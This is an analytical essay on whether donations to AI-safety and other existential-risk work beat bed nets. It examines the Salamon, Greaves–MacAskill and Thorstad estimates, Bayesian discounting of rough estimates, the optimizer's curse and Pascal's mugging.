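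In 2013 Alexander Kruel, who had posted on Less Wrong as XiXiDu, published the claim that each dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saved eight lives, presenting it as a quotation from Salamon. The Institute's defenders rightly objected that her talk had been about funding work on AI risk in general, and that Kruel had unfairly left out her warnings. But he had not made up the claim. Soon after the talk, Salamon had told a donor, who was choosing between giving $1,000 to the Institute and giving it to a charity for research on ageing, that the Institute reduced the risk at a rate she estimated, very crudely, at eight current lives per dollar donated.

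Besides complaining about the missing context, Muehlhauser said that the estimate was much less robust than Salamon had suggested. Salamon agreed. The question looked more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and her estimate was now lower, though still high. How much a donor should discount such an estimate before acting on it is a separate problem.

### A lower bound for AI

Greaves and MacAskill chose numbers for AI that they considered very conservative. They admitted that there was no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves. Experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI between 1% and 10%, so they assumed at least 0.1% over the coming century. They then estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying 0.1% by 1% gives a one in 100,000 chance that the spending prevents a catastrophe.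 If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion living people, the $1 billion saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bed nets save a life for $4,000, so a donor who counts only people alive today would do about three times as much good by funding nets. But this conclusion depends on the inputs. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% instead of 0.1%, the cost of saving a life by reducing that risk falls to $250, which is less than the cost with nets. If $1 billion averts one catastrophe in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the cost rises to $1.25 million. Greaves and MacAskill had surveys to support their figure for the risk, but only their own judgement for how much of it $1 billion would avert.

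The estimate also dates from a time when the only major foundation focused on the subject spent under $30 million a year on it. The field now expects well over $1 billion in 2026, and the next billion may achieve less than the first would have. Some of the catastrophes the estimate covers would leave people alive under a hostile AI or a permanent dictatorship, so counting every case as eight billion deaths overstates how many lives a donation could save.

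The table compares what $1 million buys in each calculation, counting only people now alive.

| Calculation | Reduction in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid survey, every impact fatal | 1 in 100 million | 100 | $10,000 |
| Asteroid survey, Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 200 billion | 0.04 | $25 million |
| AI, Salamon | 1 in 875 | 8 million | 12.5 cents |
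| AI, Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100 million | 80 | $12,500 |

The two AI estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, but they don't flatly contradict each other, because Salamon was making a best guess and Greaves and MacAskill were looking for a lower bound. Her 7% risk is 70 times their 0.1%. Nearly all the rest of the gap, a factor of about 1,600, comes from different assumptions about how much of the risk a dollar removes. People who dispute these appeals mostly argue about the chance of disaster, but the assumed effect of a dollar explains more of the difference between these estimates.

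Estimates of the cost of saving a life through ordinary aid have also changed. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer quoted $200, a twentieth of the figure Greaves and MacAskill later used for bed nets. A 20-fold difference is a problem, but a much smaller one than a 100,000-fold difference.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from living, and most advocates count those lives in the calculation. For their smallest estimate, Greaves and MacAskill suppose that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives per century. That makes 100 trillion future people, or 12,500 for everyone alive now. If each counts as much as a living person, the price of saving a life through AI safety falls from $12,500 to $1.

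The next table gives their results for $100 of spending. Spent on nets, $100 saves 0.025 lives.

| $100 spent on | If 100 trillion people are to come | If a billion billion | If a trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 lives | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Spaceguard Survey, to 2012 | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Pandemic defences | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |

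Every option beats nets by a wide margin if the largest estimate of the future's size is used, but only AI safety does with the smallest. Greaves and MacAskill consider the largest figure their main estimate. They reach it by allowing some small chance that people will settle other star systems or that digital minds will exist in huge numbers. These futures are so big that even a slight chance of one outweighs everything else in the estimate. This worried them, so they also gave the smaller figures. Decision theorists disagree about whether such small probabilities should count for so much.

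How many people will live in the future is a hard factual question, but even a correct forecast can't settle the ethical question of whether it would be bad for them never to exist. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but on this view it would not make anyone worse off by preventing them from being born. Two donors who agree about every fact, but disagree about this view, could still differ by a factor of 12,500 on the cost per life saved.

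The calculation also depends on future lives being good on the whole and counting as much as present ones, however distant they are. If a donor discounts the future by 1% a year, one life today outweighs about 20,000 lives a thousand years from now. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument fails with even a modest discount of this kind. Most philosophers reject such discounting, but in one survey of economists who specialise in the question, only 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

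AI is partly an exception. If a badly designed AI or a dictator took lasting control, a large population might still exist and live badly. Preventing that would improve the lives of people who would exist anyway, which a wider range of ethical views count as a benefit.

A donor can also give some weight to the future without counting trillions of future people at full value. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out that the asteroid surveys it considers are as cost-effective as aid that saves a life for $1,000 if humanity's whole future is worth ten times as much as the people alive today. Many people would probably accept that valuation.

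### Does the danger end?

Anyone who multiplies by 100 trillion people is assuming that humanity will last another 10,000 centuries once it is past the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people who think the risk is high now have little reason to expect humanity to survive that long.

*High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model from Toby Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving the present century is then worth v ÷ r, including the value of the centuries that may follow. That is five centuries of value if the risk is 20% per century, and 1,000 if it is 0.1%.

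Suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It raises the chance of survival by f × r. Multiplying this by v ÷ r cancels the r, so the project is worth f × v. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely is worth one century. When the risk is higher, the project removes more of it, but the future it protects is expected to be shorter.

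This greatly changes the cost of saving a life through AI safety. If the risk from all causes is 20% per century and ten billion people live in each century, the reduction in risk that Greaves and MacAskill expect from spending $1 billion on AI safety would save 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. That is still half the cost of saving a life with bed nets, but far more than $1.

Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions, but finds astronomical values only when the risk is low. If the value of later centuries grows in proportion to how far off they are, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half of this century's value when the risk is 20%, and 500 times its value when the risk is 0.02%. If value grows faster, the figures become 4.5 times and about five million times. If value does not grow and the risk starts at 20%, even a project that cut the risk by a tenth in every century for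 ever would be worth only five-ninths of one century's value.

A second paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024), argues that leading calculations contain three mistakes, and that correcting them brings the value of reducing existential risk well below the usual estimates. One mistake is to credit a project with reducing the risk over the whole future. Thorstad's blog post *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)* opens with a claim by Nick Bostrom that removing one millionth of one percentage point of existential risk is worth at least 100 million lives. To count all those lives, we must assume that humanity also survives every later century. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting another billion years, the risk per century must be no more than about two in a million.

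Another mistake is to ignore other dangers. Preventing a plague is worth less if a nuclear war may wipe out humanity soon afterwards. The last mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have, although most demographers expect the population to start shrinking by around 2100. MacAskill has pictured a future with 50 quadrillion people. A projection that Thorstad cites puts the number at 30 billion at most, even with optimistic birth rates and no risk of extinction. With 30 billion future people, saving a life through AI safety would cost roughly $3,000, close to the cost of saving one with bed nets.

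In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejects these corrections. He argues that because the future might hold 10^52 people, even a small chance that Thorstad is wrong keeps the expected value enormous.

The main reply to Thorstad is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high while people learn to handle powerful new technologies and then drops permanently to a very low level. If only this century is dangerous and the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century, surviving it again gives humanity an expected 10,000 more centuries, and the cost of saving a life through AI safety returns to $1. But this reply depends on the dangerous period being short. If 20 more centuries each carried a 20% risk, humanity would have about a 1% chance of reaching safety, and saving a life would cost about $80.

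Riley Harris, who summarised *High risk, low reward* for the Effective Altruism Forum, describes three arguments for the hypothesis that Thorstad rejects:

- People will become wiser. Thorstad finds no precise version of this that supports a large fall in risk.
- Richer societies will spend more on safety. He thinks this the best of the three, but it relies on a model in which consumption drives the risk, when new technology seems the likelier cause.
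- People will spread to other planets. This would help against asteroids, but much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

Readers of the summary complained that Thorstad had discussed AI only in a footnote. Many people believe in a time of perils because they expect a well-designed superhuman AI to manage the other dangers, so this is a serious gap. Another reader answered that nobody has shown that AI would do this either.

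Thorstad's defenders and critics also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Believing that the danger will pass requires good arguments, and the existing ones are not very good. But an expected value calculation can include the possibility that the danger will pass even if it is unproven. If there is a 10% chance that this is the only dangerous century, saving a life costs about $10, still far less than with bed nets. So Thorstad is right that the astronomical figures depend on an assumption that advocates often leave unstated, but to get rid of those figures he would have to show that the assumption is very unlikely, not just unproven.

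### How far forecasters disagree

For AI, the most-cited figures come from a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that the median researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The means were above 10%, so some researchers gave much higher answers. Rewording the question can therefore halve the estimated cost of saving a life.

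Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, collects criticisms of the survey in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. The author Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the survey part of a well-funded panic campaign by people already worried about existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, complained that many of the questions were written from that point of view. Weiss-Blatt's complaint is about motives and doesn't show the answers are wrong. Dietterich's matters more, since the wording evidently did affect the answers. Another problem is that researchers who know how to build AI have no special record of forecasting extinction.

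Estimates for other risks vary at least as widely. Greaves and MacAskill cite a paper that used three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next century, with results ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They set aside the method with the highest result and took a geometric mean of the others, which gave 1 in 22,000. An ordinary average would have stayed close to the higher of the remaining estimates, so the choice of average can matter as much as the evidence when estimates are this far apart.

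### What a country should spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its income a country should devote to reducing AI risk. He leaves future generations out of his main calculation. American policymakers value preventing one death at around $10 million, so sparing one person a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000. That is more than annual American GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

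In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everybody at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Halving either the risk or the value of a life lowers the baseline figure to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure is 5.9%. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, it is 29.5%. If the risk is 0.1%, the number that Greaves and MacAskill used for a whole century, the best amount to spend is zero.

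Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was too low or the spending reduced it too little. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said the right amount was far above current spending, and his modelling suggests at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

These amounts are hard to reconcile with his own inputs. In the baseline case, spending a full year's GDP reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. This costs $85,000 per person, but the reduction is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model seems to count the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. Lashkari questions whether a country can choose its safety spending separately from how fast it builds AI, since many proposed safety measures would also slow development.

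The case for spending more than we do now depends mostly on what the first few billion dollars would achieve, and it doesn't require Jones's percentages. Jones is much more pessimistic about what that money would achieve than Greaves and MacAskill are. In his baseline case, the first $1 billion removes roughly one part in 90,000 of the risk, while they assume one part in 100. If their lower bound is right, $1 billion saves about 3,400 Americans in expectation, for under $300,000 each. Any regulator who values a life at $10 million should approve that spending. Shulman and Thornley, in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risk, without any appeal to distant generations.

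A donor has a harder choice than the regulator because the donor could buy malaria nets instead. At $12,500 per life saved worldwide, AI safety is a very good purchase for a government, but a donor who counts only living people could save three of them by spending the same money on nets.

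## How far should a rough estimate be discounted?

Anna Salamon told her audience not to trust her estimate of eight lives saved per dollar too much. A donor choosing between AI research and bed nets also needs to know how much to discount it. Halving the estimate would still leave AI research far ahead, but dividing it by 100,000 would put bed nets ahead.

Karnofsky proposed an answer in GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing with donors who multiplied their best guesses together and gave to the charity with the highest result. They admitted that their estimates were rough but said they were unbiased, meaning that the errors would average out to zero. Karnofsky thought this approach was a mistake even if the estimates were unbiased.

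He asked readers to imagine choosing between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one, because few restaurants are perfect and three 5-star reviews could easily be luck. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, deals with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Under the same rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70. Adding even one such review to each restaurant would put the older one ahead.

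The number of imaginary reviews is a judgement call. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a larger number, and that little-known beers overtook famous ones in its rankings when it switched to a smaller number. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average rating of its beers, but nobody knows how much good the average charity does per dollar, or whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities.

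### Weighing an estimate against a prior

Bayesian adjustment moves a rough estimate toward the donor's prior, which is what the donor believed before seeing the estimate. The less reliable the estimate is, the further it moves. In Karnofsky's model, for which Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics, the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures the curve's spread, and about two thirds of cases fall within one standard deviation of the middle.

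Say the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is e, with an error whose standard deviation is r. For each possible true value t, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of t by the probability of getting the estimate e if t were true. Multiplying two normal curves gives a third one, and its peak, which is also its mean, lies where

(t − m) ÷ s² = (e − t) ÷ r²

Solving for t gives the adjusted estimate:

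t = (m ÷ s² + e ÷ r²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ r²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

Karnofsky's examples use a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which reduces the formula to e ÷ (1 + r²), where e is the estimate and r is the standard deviation of its error. An estimate of 10 then falls to 5 when r is 1, to 1 when r is 3, and to about 0.1 when r is 10, which is almost the same value a donor would have expected without the estimate.

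Rough estimates of enormous benefits usually have enormous errors. Karnofsky considered a claim of size X whose error is also X, so that the true value could easily be zero or twice the claim. The adjusted estimate is then X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 1 counts for 0.5, a claim of 10 for about 0.1 and a claim of 100 for about 0.01, so exaggerating a claim beyond 1 weakens the case. He used this result against Pascal's mugging.

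It also explains why he disliked flat discounts. A large enough estimate is still large after a 99% discount, which some donors consider very careful. He wanted the discount to depend on how weak the estimate was and how far it was from what a donor would expect from experience.

However, larger claims lead to smaller adjusted estimates here because the error is assumed to grow as fast as the claim. If the error grew with the square root of X, the adjusted estimate would be X ÷ (X + 1), which keeps rising but never exceeds 1. More generally, a poorly supported claim can't move this prior very far, whatever its size.

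### Kaas's reply

Steven Kaas answered Karnofsky in 2013 with *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, which MIRI paid him to write. Kaas said his brief was to combine readers' objections to Karnofsky's essay, or to write whatever synthesis he thought accurate. MIRI had an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

He began with an example that supports Karnofsky. A donor is considering a charity that invents metawidgets, and has three possibilities in mind:

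- There is a 49.99% chance that metawidgets are impossible, so the donation is worth 0.
- There is a 50% chance that they are modestly useful, for repairing printers, say. The donation is then worth 1.
- There is a 0.01% chance that they do something wonderful such as curing lung cancer, and the donation is worth 100.

The expected value of the donation is 0.51, and the wonderful outcome contributes only 0.01 of it. Somebody then analyses metawidgets, using a method that finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. The analysis gives 100. The method gives that answer two thirds of the time if the true value is 100, and one sixth of the time if it isn't. The result therefore multiplies the odds of the wonderful outcome by four, but that only raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,500. The expected value of the donation rises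 from 0.51 to 0.54.

This discount on a claim of 100 is large but reasonable. More evidence can overcome it. If three independent analyses all gave 100, the wonderful outcome would contribute more to the expected value than the modest one. After ten such analyses, the wonderful outcome would be about 99% likely.

Kaas's objections were about how Karnofsky applied the idea. One is that an estimate may already contain a prior. Suppose an analyst shares the donor's prior and has raw evidence pointing to 10, with an error of 1. The analyst adjusts the estimate toward that prior and publishes 5. A donor who mistakes the 5 for raw evidence will adjust it again and get 2.5. Even an analyst who has only thrown out the results that looked too good to be true has already done part of the donor's discounting.

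This is correct, but Kaas did not think it was his most important point, and he accepted that an intuitive adjustment might still be better than taking the estimate literally. The estimate also depends on whose prior went into it. People who work for an AI risk charity probably started out more optimistic about AI risk work than the average donor. Such a donor shouldn't repeat the staff's discount, but has reason to replace the staff's prior with a more sceptical one.

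Kaas's main objection was to the prior itself. In a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations from the middle is about 10^22 times less likely than one at the middle. A donor who starts with this prior has practically ruled out such a value before hearing any evidence. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint in the comments under GiveWell's essay about a chart in which an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. If the prior and the error were both right, an estimate that high would turn up less than once in a trillion tries. Someone who saw one should conclude that the model is wrong instead of settling on 5, which is five standard deviations from both the middle of the prior and the estimate.

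The chart with an error of 10 doesn't have this problem, because an estimate of 10 is then quite ordinary. But it still uses the same very confident prior, and Kaas argued that history doesn't support such a prior. He quoted Carl Shulman, another writer on existential risk, who pointed out that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, fewer than one charity in ten thousand should be even four standard deviations better than the median, and fewer than one in a hundred billion should be seven better, so a donor with that prior would have dismissed the evidence for vaccines.

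Karnofsky had said that his conclusions would also hold for a log-normal prior, in which the order of magnitude of a charity's value follows the bell curve. This prior fits the history better, since it lets some charities be hundreds of times better than others, but it weakens the result. Suppose charities typically differ from the middle one by a factor of 10, and a calculation that could easily be off by a factor of 100 puts a project's value at 10,000 times the middle charity's. The formula turns the claimed four orders of magnitude into 0.8, so the project is most likely about six times better. Its expected value is higher, at about 53 times the middle charity's, because it has a small chance of being far better. With no evidence, the expected value would have been about 14 times the middle charity's. The discount is still enormous, but a claim ten times as large, with the same error,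 would now raise the expected value by about 60% instead of lowering it.

### How much doubt is needed to change the decision?

A large discount need not change where the money goes. Kaas treated Salamon's estimate as either right or worthless, and compared donating on the basis of it with donating to aid that saves a life for $1,000. When only people alive now are counted, the aid is the better choice only if the estimate has less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. He thought that much doubt was very hard to justify.

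But an estimate can also be too high without being worthless. With Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs, AI safety work still saves lives fairly cheaply, but it is less cost-effective than bed nets if only people now alive count.

Kaas also tried a prior under which only one charity in a million saves at least 100,000 lives per $1 million. A donor could still find one, because most of the million charities aren't trying to save as many lives as possible, and many, such as donkey sanctuaries, can be ruled out at a glance. Everyday evidence can also overcome long odds. People can recognize an old friend in a foreign city from one look at their face, even though the chance that any given person there is that friend is tiny.

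Karnofsky, too, appealed to history, arguing that people have made many rough calculations that promised enormous benefits and that few of the projects worked out. Kaas replied that if each project had a 10% chance of success, a handful of failures would be only moderate evidence against such calculations. Five such projects would all fail 59% of the time. A few hundred failures would be much stronger evidence, but neither of them had a list of past projects to count.

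In the comments under Kaas's essay, Karnofsky wrote that he agreed with its title and always had. He said that Bayesian adjustment rules out charities that rely on the size of the potential benefit without making a strong case for their impact, and that he had never claimed it rules out existential risk charities. This fits the 2011 essay, which criticised people who said that any imaginable chance of saving humanity would justify a donation.

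He also said that his prior described how good an action is compared with others, including effects that a calculation leaves out. He denied that it made any particular event nearly impossible. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who commented on the essay, pointed out that saving a life in a poor country may also affect the distant future, so an existential risk charity need not be astronomically better than a health charity, even if the future is very large. He added that the prior should describe what people could reasonably have expected when they chose a project. A few brilliant successes don't refute it, just as a few soaring stocks don't show that investors could have spotted them.

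Beckstead's version answers part of the objection from history, though people who fund vaccines today can see in advance that vaccines are an unusually good purchase. It also moves much of the dispute from the formula to indirect effects, which nobody has measured well. By the end, Karnofsky and Kaas agreed that an existential risk charity needs a strong overall case. Karnofsky thought they might disagree about how strong the case must be, and that they probably disagreed about whether MIRI had made one.

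### The optimizer's curse

Most donors compare several charities and choose the one that looks best, but its estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. A donor who considers each estimate separately will miss this additional source of error.

A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gave a small example. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. One is labelled 50 and holds exactly 50. The other nine each hold 45, but their labels are noisy, because somebody rolled two 20-sided dice for each box and added the difference between them to the true number. Those nine labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Although the labels are unbiased, someone who picks the box with the highest one gets 45 coins, five fewer than the accurately labelled box holds.

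Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied its size. In their simplest case, all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest of three estimates is then too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. So if ten charities each save 100 lives per million dollars and the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives, the top charity will appear to save about 177 on average.

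Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, because it was chosen for its high estimate, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate (the estimate minus the true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen option's must average zero or more.

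The curse is weaker when the options really do differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler first miscalculated this effect, and their 2007 correction shows that the curse shrinks more slowly than they had thought as the differences grow. If three options are one standard deviation apart, the buyer picks the best one 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

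The curse is also weaker if the estimates share their errors. If every AI safety group uses the same estimate of the risk, and that estimate is too high, all the groups look better than they are, but their order doesn't change. AI research as a whole still looks too good compared with nets, so sharing an error within one cause doesn't protect donors who are choosing between causes.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is expecting too much from a decision, which doesn't mean the decision was bad. This is right if all the estimates are equally reliable, because the top charity is still the best bet and the donor should only expect less from it. When some estimates are much rougher than others, as with the coins, the choice itself can be wrong.

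The blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) simulates a donor choosing among 30 charities, half "grounded" and half "speculative". Both kinds were equally good on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the grounded charities and 200 for the speculative ones. A donor who chose the charity with the highest estimate picked a speculative one 93% of the time, and this was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

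Smith and Winkler correct the estimates with the same formula Karnofsky used. With a prior mean of zero, it multiplies each grounded estimate by 1 ÷ (1 + (50 ÷ 100)²), or 0.8, and each speculative one by 1 ÷ (1 + (200 ÷ 100)²), or 0.2. A speculative charity's estimate must then be four times as high as a grounded charity's for the two to rank equally. With this correction, the simulated donor chose a grounded charity 90% of the time and chose correctly between the two kinds 75% of the time.

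An advocate of AI research can reasonably reply that speculative projects may also differ more in how much good they do. If their true effects had a standard deviation of 400 lives, their factor would also be 0.8, and they would need no extra discount. The discount therefore depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between projects. Those differences could well be huge in existential risk work, since some projects may accomplish nothing or even make things worse, but nobody can observe them.

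### Priors that nobody has

The main practical objection to all these corrections is that donors rarely have the data to make them. A former GiveWell analyst who had been responsible for its main cost-effectiveness calculations raises this objection in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. The analyst accepts that the curse is serious but thinks the standard remedy rarely works for charities. To set the prior and the error properly, a donor would need a long record of earlier estimates and the results that followed. Most charities have never measured their results well enough to provide one, and a new cause has no results to measure.

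A donor could make up a prior, but the result might mean very little, because entering a made-up number in a formula doesn't make it any better founded. The analyst describes guessing the chance that somebody will build a working computer copy of a human brain within the analyst's lifetime. The first guess was 1 in 10,000, the second was 1 in 100, and the compromise was 1 in 1,000.

Karnofsky had largely conceded this. He said a proper adjustment was usually too hard to calculate, so he preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it. The analyst replies that someone who really has a prior could draw it and do the calculation, so Karnofsky was just using good judgement and shouldn't call it Bayesian. This complaint about the name seems fair, and it matters because a mathematical label can make a hunch look more rigorous than it is.

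A donor can't avoid the problem by leaving the prior out, because taking an estimate literally is the same, in the formula, as using a prior so wide that a charity a million times better than average would be no surprise. Few people believe charities vary that much. The choice of prior can also change the adjusted estimate a great deal. An estimate of 10 with an error of 5 becomes 0.4 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 9.4 if it is 20. Reporting one adjusted figure as the correct answer hides how much it depends on the prior.

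GiveWell has tried a less ambitious method for treating children for parasitic worms. The case for treatment depends heavily on follow-ups to a single experiment, which found surprisingly large gains in income, so GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13. titotal warns against also applying a full correction for the optimizer's curse, because GiveWell's discount already accounts for the chance of a lucky experiment, which is one cause of the curse. Kaas's warning about discounting twice applies to sceptics as well as enthusiasts.

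Coverage Critic recommends looking at a project through several models, asking experts who think in different ways, and favouring work with observable results. A donor can't use these methods to calculate the size of the discount, but they can help show whether a project looks good only under one set of assumptions. Knowing that is often more useful than a discount based on a made-up prior.

### What fundraisers can do about the error

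A fundraiser who wants donors to discount an estimate less has to make it more reliable, and independent evidence does this best. The formula reduced the estimate of 10, with an error of 10, to 0.1. If ten people reached the same figure by unrelated methods, each with the same error, the adjusted estimate would be 0.9. With a hundred people, it would be 5.

But the methods must be unrelated. If half the variance comes from an assumption that everyone shares, the adjusted estimate cannot rise above about 0.2, however many people repeat the calculation. Estimates from ten staff members at one charity who have read the same books and argued with one another for years are closer to one independent estimate than to ten. Averaging them also won't remove a bias in favour of the staff's own work, which Kaas admitted was likely in any organisation's estimate of its own effectiveness.

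Fundraisers should also collect evidence about the most uncertain part of the calculation. Suppose the size of a risk is uncertain by a factor of 3, and the share of it that a dollar removes is uncertain by a factor of 100. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 114. Learning the exact size of the risk would only reduce this to 100, so evidence that the work succeeds would help much more. A biosecurity charity can test whether its air filters stop infections, even though it can't test whether they prevent extinction. An AI safety group can ask an outside specialist to review its research, as Open Philanthropy did before its larger grant to MIRI.

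Donors can't work out how far to discount an estimate if a charity publishes only the midpoint, because the discount depends on the estimate's error. Two charities could both advertise a value of 10, one with an error of 1 and the other with an error of 10. Under Karnofsky's prior, the first is worth 5 and the second 0.1. Calling the estimate conservative doesn't help much, since even if the second charity cut its figure by 75%, it would still be claiming 25 times its adjusted value.

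A range would be better than a midpoint, but even an honest range can mislead donors if they don't know how the charity arrived at it. They need to know whether the analysts have already lowered the estimate because it seemed implausibly high. Otherwise, they may discount it a second time for the same reason. They also need to know whether the charity compared many projects and is advertising the one with the highest estimate, because that estimate is probably too high.

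Charities won't provide any of this if donors reward the largest number. GiveWell warned in its essay that such donors give every charity a reason to say it works on the most valuable problem and to withhold details that might lower the estimate. Karnofsky's own rule was to ask for more evidence the more money someone wanted from him.

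## Can a tiny chance of success justify an appeal?

Suppose a donor has no doubts about a charity's estimate that their gift has a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing human extinction. So much is at stake that the gift has a higher expected value than the same money spent on bed nets. Some people would give for that reason. Others think it is foolish to pass up a fairly reliable benefit for something that will almost certainly make no difference, even if the estimate is right.

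### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. The number has more digits than the universe has atoms, but special notation expresses it in a few characters. A bigger threat is less believable, but the stranger can name a far bigger number without making his story much longer. The harm he threatens can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks, so that paying has the higher expected value.

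Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation. He worried that an AI built to calculate this way would have no instinct to refuse. One possible reason he gave for his own reluctance was that people resist arguments that "anyone could make".

Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. The victim is Blaise Pascal, who argued that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal how likely it is that he has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits for this answer before offering 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one happy day. The offer is worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

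An appeal for donations to prevent human extinction can look uncomfortably similar to the mugger's offer in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging". The donor gives a small sum and the stakes are enormous, but one gift is very unlikely to decide the outcome, and the donor will never find out whether it did. The mugger also asks Pascal to picture the faces of all the orphans who will benefit.

But the mugger chooses the reward after hearing the probability, so he can always name one large enough to justify paying him, unless the probability is zero. A charity that counts only people now alive can't do this, because it can't claim to save more than about eight billion people. A charity that also counts future people comes closer, since it can choose among population forecasts that differ by many orders of magnitude. The mugger also offers no evidence beyond his word and his appearance, whereas biosecurity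 researchers can explain how an engineered disease would spread and which defences might stop it.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers asked why paying the stranger should make the deaths less likely. Perhaps he would kill the people only if he got the money, and the two possibilities would cancel out. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The objection is usually weaker against a charity, because research into a danger seems more likely to reduce it than to increase it, though the dispute over the OpenAI grant shows that this isn't guaranteed.

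The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* points out that the term applies only when the probability is tiny, though people sometimes use it for any argument with high stakes. If AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, worrying about it is not Pascalian. An appeal for donations does raise the problem when a donation has only a tiny chance of preventing the catastrophe.

### Fanaticism and its price

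In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of success, however small, is worth pursuing if the prize is large enough. It is harder to reject than its name suggests.

Most people would swap a project that is certain to save one life for one with a 99% chance of saving ten, and then swap that one for a project with a 98% chance of saving a hundred. If every further swap also multiplies the lives saved by ten and cuts the chance of success by 1% of its current value, the chance falls below 1 in a trillion after about 2,750 swaps. Someone who thinks each swap is an improvement but still prefers the first project to the last has circular preferences.

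To avoid the circle without accepting fanaticism, a person has to refuse at least one swap, and so treat a slight loss of probability as mattering more than saving ten times as many people. One reason to refuse is that value might have a ceiling, so that extra lives eventually add almost nothing. But then someone choosing between two disasters near the ceiling would hardly care that one killed ten times as many people as the other.

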